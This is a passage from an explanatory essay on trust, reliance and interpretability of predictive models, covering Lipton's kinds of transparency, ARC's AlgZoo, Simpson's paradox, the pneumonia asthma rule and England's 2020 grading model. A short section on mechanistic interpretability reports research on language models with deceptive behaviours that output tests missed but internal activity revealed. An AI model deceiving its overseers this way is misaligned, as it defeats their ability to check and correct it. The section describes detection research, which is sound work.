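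Trust based on a record doesn't require anyone to see the model's workings. Jacovi and colleagues describe it as trust in the method of evaluation, and they list three kinds of evidence:

- An expert's opinion can reassure people who couldn't judge the model themselves, but they then have to trust the expert.
- Results from actual use come from the right kind of cases, but nobody controls which cases turn up, and the true outcomes may be missing.
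- A test set may be less realistic, but its designers can aim it at a particular contract, for instance by comparing results for people of different races.

A test supports trust in a model only if the recorded outcomes are correct, conditions have not changed much since, and the test measures what the user is counting on. The last condition is hard to meet for fairness, for example, because each of its several formal measures covers a different part of what people mean by it, and no model can satisfy them all.

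A model's reasoning and its track record can each give someone good grounds to trust it, though either can mislead. A plausible explanation of the reasoning may be false, and a good record may come from patients unlike those the model will be used on. On this view, a person can have good grounds to trust a model they don't understand, and even a perfect understanding gives them no grounds for trust if they can't tell good reasoning from bad.

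### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a model, while reliance is the behaviour of following its advice, whatever one thinks of it. The two often don't match. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which people say they trust a system but don't use it. It also cites a study across several cultures in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

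*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which people received information about how a computerised adviser worked. The information helped them match their confidence to the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Questionnaires therefore can't replace observation. They can also conflate trust with judgments about the system. Everett and colleagues note that trust scales often include questions such as whether ChatGPT is reliable, which concerns the system's qualities rather than the user's willingness to depend on it.

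Observed behaviour also needs careful scoring. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, meaning whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Sixteen of the studies reported how often people's final decisions were correct and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, but neither figure shows whether people could tell good advice from bad.

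In most of the experiments now, participants decide alone, see the advice and then decide again. Researchers can then calculate two further measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept that answer.

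The example of the 1,000 scans shows what these measures add. In the version where the person and the model share no errors, suppose the person might change their mind only about the 200 scans where the model disagrees with them.

| How the person settles disagreements | Agreement with the model | Final accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
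| Never follows the model | 80% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the right answer | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The person who always follows the model and the person who never listens to it have the same accuracy. The perfect supervisor and the person who tosses a coin agree with the model equally often, and if we look only at agreement, both seem to rely on it less than the person who follows it blindly. The last two columns distinguish all four people by showing how often each took good advice and how often each resisted bad advice.

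Ten of the 22 studies used an older way of scoring, which compares the final decision with the advice and the correct answer but ignores the person's initial answer. It counts someone as over-relying on the AI when their final decision matches its mistake, even if they had made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

Even with better formulas, the experiments are still unrealistic. Twenty of the 22 studies used members of the public or paid online workers rather than people who make such decisions for a living, and about a third used a simulated AI. By the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, many participants may have had too little at stake for their behaviour to reveal much about trust. Two-step experiments also make people commit to an answer before seeing the model's, which a busy doctor with the output already on the screen may never do.

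### The case against calibrating trust

Researchers often use the term "trust calibration" for the effort to match people's trust to a system's trustworthiness. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to treating trust calibration as the general goal of AI assistance.

In one hypothetical case, a hiker reaches a fork in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, and the tool is right about the distance. The hiker takes that path, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the tool matched its accuracy about distance, but the decision still turned out badly. The hiker could also have dealt with the uncertainty by waiting for the fog to clear, turning back or calling someone with more experience.

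In a small-world problem, the options and possible outcomes are known, and further information can fill in any missing probabilities. In a large-world problem, people may not know all the options or possible outcomes, and may not have decided what they want. Calibration requires a stable right answer to compare the advice with. Benk and Sokol argue that large-world decisions often have no such answer, partly because people's goals can change while they are deciding, sometimes under the influence of the AI itself. Many experiments avoid this difficulty by replacing a messy decision with a question that has a known answer.

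The objection holds against using calibrated trust to measure whether someone decided well. It is much weaker against aiming for calibrated trust in a single prediction, and Benk and Sokol themselves accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. Whether a lung nodule is malignant has an answer, so a doctor's trust in an estimate can match the estimate's track record well or badly. But a doctor whose trust is perfectly calibrated could still make the wrong decision about whether a frail patient should have surgery. Some predictions that seem well defined also can't be checked. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

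The hiker's story is also weaker than it first seems. One bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was bad, as Benk and Sokol admit when they discuss how strongly people judge decisions by results. Part of the problem was that the tool met a contract about distance when the hiker needed one about safety. Stating the contract, as Jacovi and colleagues recommend, might have exposed the mismatch. But the objection still partly holds, because even then the hiker wouldn't have received advice to turn back.

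### Trusting a tool

Some philosophers think that trust is the wrong word for any attitude to a machine. Their argument owes much to *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986), which argues that trusting people differs from merely relying on them because someone who trusts relies on another's good will rather than on their habits or fears. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, used his routine as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on any concern for them.

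A predictive model is more like Kant's routine than like a friend. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) concludes that people can't properly trust AI systems the way they trust a doctor, because the systems have no good will towards patients and no motive to act in their interests.

How far this applies depends on whether Baier was right about good will, which many philosophers doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that people trust strangers without assuming any good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. Later writers have also made Baier's test stricter. Baier wrote that people who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down", but *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that most of the literature has kept only betrayal. It is easier to imagine a machine letting someone down than betraying them, but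 on Baier's view even being let down requires more than a failed expectation.

The philosopher Katherine Hawley offered an alternative that Jacovi and colleagues adapted into their idea of a contract. For Hawley, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will do it, whatever their motive. This account doesn't require good will, but a model doesn't make commitments either. Jacovi and colleagues say the word contract implies an obligation on the developer. They prefer to speak of trust because people treat AI as though it had intentions, and Everett and colleagues cite evidence that they do. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Evidence of how people think and talk helps predict what they will do, but it doesn't show that they are right to think of a model this way.

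*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) proposes treating trust as a property of reliance, a concept that applies to tools without controversy. Roughly, people trust a system more when they can rely on it appropriately with less checking. A radiologist who checks the model's reading of every tenth scan trusts it more than one who checks them all. Researchers can measure this without guessing at a machine's motives. The reliance must be appropriate, since a radiologist might also stop checking because the queue is long.

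We can speak of trusting a predictive model as long as we mean believing that it will do what we are counting on it to do, with something to lose if it doesn't. The good will of the people involved still matters. Jacovi and colleagues treat confidence in a model that comes from confidence in its developer as trust between people, and leave it out of their account. A logistic regression can't betray a patient whose sepsis it fails to detect, but a company that overstated its accuracy or a hospital that never tested it may well have let the patient down.

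## What makes a model transparent, and what makes it intelligible

A developer can let people inspect a model by publishing it. Whether they can follow how it makes predictions depends on who they are and what they want to know, so publishing more doesn't always help.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* divides transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it, decomposable if each part makes sense on its own, and algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training behaves. Many models have one of these properties but lack another.

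### Working through the whole model

To simulate a model, a person takes the inputs and the parameters (the numbers set by training, such as weights) and, in a reasonable time, works through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Simulating the Mayo equation takes a few minutes with a pocket calculator.

A linear model that predicts a disease from the activity of 10,000 genes does little more than multiply and add, but a person spending ten seconds on each gene would need about 28 hours to work out the prediction for one patient. Lipton admits that what counts as a "reasonable" time is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. People could still disagree about any time between a minute and a week. A network with millions of weights would take years, which is too long by any of these standards.

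Decision trees complicate the definition because even a large tree can make each prediction in a few steps. A tree with ten questions on every path can contain 1,023 questions in total. A nurse could answer the ten that apply to one patient in a minute without knowing what the tree would predict for most other patients. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two forms, one based on the size of the model and one on the computation needed for a single prediction. On either measure, a large enough linear model, rule list or tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

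Some neural networks are very compact. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a set of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, released in January 2026. One of them has ten parameters. It reads two numbers in turn and reports the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers is simply the smaller. The researchers also built a version by hand that is never wrong, and anyone can run it on paper:

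1. Start with two stored values, a = 0 and b = 0.
2. When a number x arrives, replace a with b − a + x and b with a − b − x, using the old values of a and b in both sums. Change any negative result to 0.
3. After the second number, answer "first" if a is larger and "second" if b is larger.

Given 3 and then 5, the network stores a = 3 and b = 0 after the first number. After the second, a = 0 − 3 + 5 = 2, while b = 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, which becomes 0. The output is "first", which is correct because 3 is the smaller number. The rule works because each step sets a − b to the new number minus the old a − b. After two steps, a − b is the second number minus the first, so its sign gives the answer. The trained network has slightly different weights and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, a rate the researchers worked out from the weights.

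Another network in the collection has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. A prediction takes about 2,600 multiplications, or a little over seven hours at ten seconds each, so simulating it is quicker than simulating the gene model. Yet ARC's researchers failed to understand the network fully despite substantial effort. They worked out what five of its 16 internal units do. One roughly stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how far the latest number exceeded it. Most of the other 11 units have too many connections for this kind of analysis.

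ARC's researchers count a network as explained only when they can estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its structure. This is a demanding standard, and they found it hard even to match the estimate they could get with little computation by running the network on random inputs and counting the mistakes. By an everyday standard, knowing what five units do counts as some understanding. Even so, a person could carry out every step of this network's computation correctly without seeing why the steps produce the right answer.

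### Making sense of each part

A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The gene model is fairly decomposable despite its size, because each weight gives the strength of the association between one gene's activity and the disease.

Decomposability depends on the reader knowing what the inputs mean. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) imagine explaining a breast-scan classifier by stating that some variable v affects the result. The explanation doesn't help a reader who doesn't know that v stands for tissue that looks white on the scan.

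Data scientists often make this problem worse when they build new features to improve a simple model's predictions. Suppose a hospital's linear model includes the logarithm of the ratio of a patient's highest heart rate to their average heart rate over six hours, minus the same figure for the previous six hours. If this feature has a weight of −0.4, a doctor can see the weight and do the arithmetic but would struggle to say what the weight means. With ten features like this, the model would be simulatable but not decomposable. Lipton cites earlier work in which linear models performed nearly as well as a neural network only by giving up decomposability.

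Neural networks tend to have the opposite problem. Their inputs are often recognisable, such as pixels, but their intermediate calculations have no obvious meaning. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, on their site Transformer Circuits Thread, describe how networks often use a single neuron (one of the internal units) to represent many unrelated concepts, so no single label would be right for it.

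### Why a visible weight can mislead

Even a weight on a plain input may not mean what it seems to. Lipton's example is a model of flu risk in which the association with vaccination could be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. Suppose 1,000 old people and 1,000 young people have these results:

| Group | Caught flu, vaccinated | Caught flu, unvaccinated |
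|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Young | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

Vaccinated people catch flu half as often as unvaccinated people in the same age group. But old people are more likely to catch flu and also much more likely to have had the vaccine, so vaccinated people catch flu more often overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

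A logistic regression with vaccination as its only feature would give that feature a weight of about +0.17, which multiplies the odds of flu by 1.18. Adding age group would change the weight on vaccination to about −0.8, which multiplies the odds by 0.45. Both models fit the data correctly. Adding immune deficiency, another feature Lipton mentions, could change the weight again. Someone inspecting the first model can see everything in it but won't see that age is missing unless they already suspect that age matters.

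Understanding a model is therefore different from understanding the part of the world it describes. If a pharmacist knows only whether a customer has had the vaccine, the weight of +0.17 helps predict flu, since vaccinated customers are a little more likely to catch it. But using that weight to decide whether to offer the vaccine would be a mistake. A doctor who knows that the vaccine works might make the reverse mistake and conclude from the positive weight that the model is broken, when it is predicting as well as it can from one feature.

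### How training behaves

Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm. Lipton says that for a linear model, we understand the shape of the error surface, which is how the error on past cases changes with the weights. We can also prove, he says, that training will settle on a unique solution, even for new data. This is useful to a bank that retrains its model automatically every month.

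The gene model may not meet the conditions for this guarantee. With 10,000 genes and only 500 patients, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the past cases equally well, and the learner would need an extra rule, such as a preference for small weights, to choose among them. The proof of optimality for the Florida rule list is a stronger guarantee. When Lipton was writing in 2016, the training methods for deep neural networks (those with many layers) worked well, but had no comparable guarantee that they would work on a new problem.

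Of the three kinds of transparency, algorithmic transparency is the least informative about the finished model. Training on the flu data would reliably produce a weight of +0.17 or −0.8, depending on the features, and proving that the model's weights were the best wouldn't help anyone interpret them. Lipton also notes that humans have none of the three kinds.

### Linear models compared with neural networks

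Lipton argues that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks, though researchers often recommend them as easier to interpret. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they lose simulatability when they have too many inputs and decomposability when the inputs are heavily engineered. Deep networks usually work from raw or lightly processed inputs and learn rich internal representations that researchers can turn into pictures or words.

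Because of the word "strictly", a single counterexample is enough to prove this, and the 10,000-gene model is harder to follow than the ten-parameter network. But the claim is little help in choosing between a logistic regression and a network for the same job. With 20 plain inputs, the regression has 21 numbers to read, and each weight always has the same effect on the log-odds. In a network, the effect of one input usually depends on the values of the others, so no single number describes it.

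Lipton's point about raw inputs also covers only part of decomposability, which requires the parameters and calculations to make sense too. A network with familiar inputs, such as pixels, still has millions of unfamiliar weights. Lipton concedes that linear models seem to have the better track record in studying the natural world, but knows of no theoretical reason why they must. A linear model with a few plain inputs is usually easier to understand than a network doing the same job, but a linear model may have many inputs or obscure ones.

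### Intelligible to whom, and for what

Erasmus and colleagues distinguish having an explanation from understanding it. Their example is a neural network that grades breast density from mammograms and agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time when a hospital used it. Someone with access to the network could list all its weights and the values of an image's pixels, and deduce the grade from them. Erasmus and colleagues argue that this deduction is an explanation in the same sense as a deduction from the laws of physics, and that it would still be one if the network were larger. However, the added complexity can prevent people from understanding the explanation, because understanding depends partly on the person. The engineer who built the network may understand an explanation that a radiologist can't.

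Some philosophers object that an account isn't a successful explanation if it helps nobody understand. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can explain things they don't yet understand, and that doing so is part of learning. The disagreement matters little to a hospital, because a radiologist who receives a list of weights is no better off whether or not the list counts as an explanation.

Erasmus and colleagues quote the philosopher Henk de Regt, who says a scientist finds a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A doctor who knows that a spiky edge matters much more for a patient at 30% risk than for one at 2% passes this test of understanding for the Mayo equation. Someone who spends seven hours working through the 432-parameter network with a calculator doesn't pass it for the network, even if they get the right output.

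Disclosing more about a model can leave people feeling less informed. In the user study *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants found information about a model's architecture both hard to understand and not detailed enough. They preferred a chart of the most important features and a picture of where the model's decisions change. The researchers suggest that participants may not have counted the architectural details because they couldn't understand them.

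What people need to understand about a model also depends on their goals. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, contrast the builder of a system, who wants to know whether it is working as intended, with a person subject to its decisions, who may want to know how to get a better result next time. They compare simplified accounts of complex models to Newton's physics, which is accurate enough for most engineering but not for satellite navigation. An expert who knows where such an account stops being accurate can use it safely, but a layperson who takes it for the whole truth may be misled, even if it is accurate for most cases.

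### Open weights and the inner workings of language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Several developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and inspect every one of these numbers. Reading nine billion weights at one per second would take about 285 years, and the reader would learn almost nothing about why the model writes what it does.

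*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. The survey covers mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first one's activity as a combination of a few patterns, ideally with one meaning each. By mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters. They have also traced the steps behind some behaviours and changed what models do by intervening on their internal activity.

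Partial understanding of a model can be useful. Barez and colleagues describe models with deceptive behaviours that standard output tests didn't reveal. Researchers detected the deception from the models' internal activity, although they were far from understanding the models as a whole.

Many other behaviours remain unexplained, and tools that work on familiar inputs can fail under distribution shift. Training one kind of analysis tool for a nine-billion-parameter model can take thousands of hours of processor time, and Barez and colleagues consider this infeasible for the largest models. Researchers often study a simpler stand-in for the original model, but the stand-in may produce the same outputs by different means, so the original may still contain deception even if they find no sign of it in the stand-in.

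*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) addresses a related problem. Most methods describe a network's activity using functions that differ in form from the network's own, so the descriptions are hard to connect to its parameters. The alternative is to split the parameters themselves into simpler components that add up to the originals. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides a model for testing such methods, and researchers can trace how this model handles concrete ideas in a story. But it has only five layers, was trained on very simple stories, and cannot reason abstractly.

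Some researchers have turned to more modest aims. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes a team's move to a "more pragmatic vision", built around tasks that researchers can test on today's models. Recent work has narrowed the gap for particular behaviours, but it is probably still widening for the largest models as a whole, since Barez and colleagues find that capabilities are growing faster than the tools can scale.

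### Predicting a device from the outside

People can also know how something will behave without being able to see inside it, as Robert Hoffman did with his word processor. Many borrowers can do the same with their credit scores. FICO, the company behind the best-known American scores, keeps its exact formula secret, but Lipton reports that it has said it uses logistic regression on features such as the debt ratio and the number of late payments. A borrower whose credit limit rises while their spending stays the same will have a lower debt ratio and can expect a better score.

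*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* calls this functional understanding, meaning knowledge of how to operate a device, as opposed to mechanistic understanding of how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. Functional understanding is also enough for the borrower's purpose. It is less dependable in unfamiliar situations, where knowing the mechanism might be the only way to predict what will happen.

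### Overrating one's own understanding

People easily mistake functional understanding for mechanistic understanding, and so believe they know more about how things work than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. People overestimated themselves more about mechanisms than about facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

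Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list several likely reasons why people overestimate how well they understand a system. People who can name its main parts tend to assume that they know how the parts work. It is also hard to say what a complete explanation would contain, so people have no clear sign that theirs is incomplete. Most people also rarely have to explain a mechanism to anyone. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also believe that they already know whatever they could easily look up. If so, publishing a model might make people feel they understand it even if they never read it.

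Chromik and colleagues tested for the illusion with a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. It used seven features and combined 100 decision trees, too many to follow. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with a SHAP explanation of each prediction. They rated their understanding, wrote down how they thought the model worked, and answered eight test questions about what it would predict. Forty people did this with a researcher present and 107 did it alone online.

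The online group rated their understanding at an average of 4.33 out of 7 before seeing any explanations and 4.75 afterwards. The rating hardly changed after they wrote an account and took the test, but it dropped to 3.64, below their initial rating, when they saw their results. They had answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, and they would have averaged 1.86 by guessing. The supervised group did only slightly better, with 2.85 correct, and their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.73.

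Some of that drop may come from discouragement at a bad result. The participants were mostly laypeople, and those online spent under four minutes on average exploring the explanations. The explanations were of an opaque model, so the experiment doesn't show how large the illusion would be for a model simple enough to read. But it does cast doubt on studies that measure understanding by asking people how well they understand, as the study of IBM's loan models did. In the supervised group, just writing an explanation lowered the average rating from 4.60 to 3.95. Online it made no significant difference, and most people lowered their rating only after seeing how often they had wrongly guessed the model's predictions.

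## Transparent models that are wrong

People can understand exactly how a model works and still get wrong answers from it. In one case, researchers found a dangerous rule in a pneumonia model before any hospital used it. England's exam regulator and American kidney specialists published their formulas, but no one withdrew them until they had affected students and patients.

### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They had records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

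One of the eight methods learned rules that anyone could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts high risk if the patient's systolic blood pressure is below 60. The complete models were harder to understand. According to Cooper and colleagues, each had between 90 and 427 rules and used a weighted vote when rules gave conflicting predictions for a patient.

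In one pneumonia dataset, this method learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the project's doctors about the rule. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and get help sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If doctors had used the rule to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have lost the care that lowered their risk.

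The discovery mattered most for a different model, a neural network with about 600 weights. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes it as the project's most accurate model. Its AUC was 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and its lead was about 0.02 on the dataset of 14,199 patients. The team assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have dealt with that, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they didn't know what else might need fixing. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy made pneumonia less dangerous. The team judged the network too risky for a trial on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

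The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk. The team preferred it because they could see the negative weight on asthma and make it positive or zero.

They may not have given up much accuracy. Cooper and colleagues compared eight models by the share of patients who died among those each model predicted would survive. These error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. Cooper and colleagues estimated that it would take at least 27,000 cases to establish a difference between logistic regression and any of the other models, and more than two million for some comparisons.

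### A model made of graphs

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients in 2015 with a generalized additive model, which turns each feature into a graph that people can inspect. It used 46 features, including age, temperature, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The formula is:

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

Here y is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death. The function g converts that probability into log-odds, the scale the Mayo equation uses. The starting value β0 is the same for every patient. Each fj is a curve showing how much each value of feature j adds to or subtracts from the log-odds.

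Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. When the curves could bend, the age curve stayed flat from 18 to 50, climbed slowly until 66, and then rose steeply.

The last sum covers pairs of features whose effects depend on each other, and a reader can view each pair as a heat map. Among patients with cancer, for example, the youngest had the highest risk, while among patients without cancer risk rose with age. Two separate curves for age and cancer couldn't represent both patterns. The model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, bringing its total to 56 terms.

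To make a prediction, the model looks up the patient's value on each graph and adds the results. The starting value is −2.2, which corresponds to a death rate of about 10%. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If every other term were zero, the total would be −0.85, which is a 30% chance of death. For a patient under 50 with the same fever, age would subtract 0.27 instead, and the chance would be 19%.

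This model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.854 for a version without the pairs and 0.843 for logistic regression. Two opaque methods that combine many decision trees had AUCs of 0.846 and 0.849.

The asthma graph had only two values, one for no and one for yes, and the value for yes was below zero. Caruana and colleagues could repair it by deleting the term or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raised the predicted risk. They had centred each graph to average zero over the training patients, so removing one wouldn't push predictions up or down overall.

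The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s team hadn't recognised either pattern, so their fear of hidden faults in the neural network was reasonable, though reading the rules had caught only one of the faults in the data.

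### What it takes to spot and fix a fault

Caruana says that nobody needs a medical background to question the asthma rule. That may be true, but it took doctors to explain the rule, and the remedy depended on their explanation. If asthma drugs had protected people from pneumonia, reversing the weight would have made the model worse.

Other graphs would puzzle most readers. The heart-rate graph, for example, showed no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The researchers checked and found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. The database recorded any normal or missing reading as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero. A reader had to know how the hospitals' data was coded, as well as what a normal heart rate is, to understand the graph.

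Choosing a better value for asthma is also difficult. Every patient in the data was in hospital, so the data can't show how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma who stay at home. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that lets doctors edit these graphs by hand, which doctors used to reset the asthma term to average risk. This is safer than leaving it below average, but probably still too low for deciding whom to admit, since the doctors in the original project thought asthma made pneumonia more dangerous.

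The same tool helped a physician correct a model that predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis. The model's risk estimate dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors had delayed sepsis treatment while they waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that the model wouldn't make sick children look healthier than they were.

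Edits can also do harm, so the tool shows how each one changes the model's performance for different groups of patients and lets users undo it. These checks are less helpful for a fault like the asthma pattern, because the data used for checking also contains it. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana points out that a model's test score rises when it learns such patterns. A corrected model may therefore score worse than the original but be safer to use.

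Caruana says removing asthma from the data wouldn't solve the problem either, and recommends keeping suspect features, letting the model learn from them, and then editing the trained model. This is probably because, without asthma, related features such as wheezing would absorb part of the pattern, and nobody would think to look for it there.

### The right answer to a different question

The asthma rule was right that, among pneumonia patients who received the usual care, those with asthma were less likely to die. A hospital could rely on it to forecast deaths under its existing practice. The rule was wrong only for deciding whom to admit, because that decision would change the care patients received.

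Caruana agrees that a model's correctness depends on its use. An insurer predicting deaths to set prices would get better forecasts by leaving the asthma term unchanged, but a hospital deciding whom to admit would need to change it.

In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) attribute the whole problem to the fact that the model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with ordinary hospital care, when its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home.

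Cooper and colleagues, the original researchers, acknowledged that they had to assume that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Testing this directly would have meant sending patients home at random, which would have been unethical. They suggested a trial that would give the model to some doctors but not others and compare how their patients did. They could see from the asthma rule that the assumption was probably false for patients with asthma.

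Lasko and colleagues credit readable models with exposing the problem, but criticise the decision to edit the asthma term and any others that looked odd. After those edits, the rest of the model still predicts what it was originally fitted to predict. The age curve, for example, reflects how hospitals treated 86-year-olds as well as how ill they were. It rises with age, as expected, so nobody would think to edit it, even though its values could be wrong for patients at home.

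Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses the term "target specification bias" for a mismatch between what decision makers want to predict and what the recorded outcomes measure. Cleaner records wouldn't have helped with the pneumonia data, since there is no reason to think anyone miscounted the deaths. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have helped either, because their outcomes would have reflected the same treatment.

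Tal takes the doctors' real target to be the risk of death if every patient received the same quality of care, whereas Lasko and colleagues describe the risk at home. A patient with asthma might do reasonably well on an ordinary ward but badly at home, so the two targets could rank patients differently. The hospital has to choose one before anyone can judge whether the model is right.

### Weights that invite the wrong treatment

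A model can predict well for its intended purpose and still mislead people who read its weights as advice. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PREDICT, a model of heart disease and stroke based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. The model estimates a five-year risk of 11% for a particular woman who smokes and takes medicine for high blood pressure. Changing only the medicine entry from yes to no lowers the estimate to 8%.

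She would be mistaken to stop taking the medicine on this basis. Doctors prescribe it to people who have had high blood pressure, and the model didn't include that history, so people on the medicine were probably at higher risk to begin with. The 11% may be a fair estimate for women like her, but the 8% comes from women who weren't taking the medicine, many of whom had never needed it.

Another model was misread during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a study of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, the model showed a lower risk of dying from COVID-19 for current smokers than for non-smokers. The paper warned against reading the result causally, but policy-makers at first took it to mean that smoking was protective. According to van Geloven and colleagues, this almost led France to leave smokers out of its plans to shield vulnerable people.

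The model also included lung disease, which probably explains the result in two ways. Smoking causes lung disease, and lung disease makes COVID-19 more dangerous, so the model attributed some of the harm from smoking to the disease. Also, a non-smoker with lung disease is more likely to have it for some other reason, such as a genetic weakness. If that weakness also makes COVID-19 more dangerous, smokers with lung disease will look safer by comparison.

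Mistakes about what a medical model can advise seem to be fairly common. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used data only from patients who had been put on the machine, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide whether to put a new patient on it. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers first name the treatment decision, then estimate the patient's risk under each option. Estimating those risks requires randomised trials or methods designed to separate causes from associations, even when the model's formula is readable.

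### England's exam grades in 2020

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of COVID-19, including A levels, which most applicants to English universities take at 18. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), by the exams regulator Ofqual, records that students were to receive the grade they would most likely have achieved. Ofqual asked teachers to give each student a grade and to rank the students in each subject.

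Teachers at some schools might grade more generously than teachers at others, so Ofqual built a model to standardise the grades. *How Ofqual Standardises Grades*, an explainer written before the results came out, described how the model would compare each school's proposed grades with its past results and keep national results broadly in line with earlier years. Ofqual published the full method on 13 August, the day students received their A-level grades.

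The central formula needs only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For each grade in a subject, the share of a school's students who should receive it was:

share = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's recent students who got that grade. The term q is the share expected this year, given the students' earlier exam results, and p is the same expectation for the school's recent students. The difference q − p therefore adjusts for a stronger or weaker year group. The multiplier r is the fraction of students whose earlier results were available.

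Suppose 10% of a school's recent chemistry students got the top grade, A*. If the expected share rose from 12% to 14% this year and r is 0.9, the school's new share is 10 + 0.9 × (14 − 12) = 11.8%. The model then assigned grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

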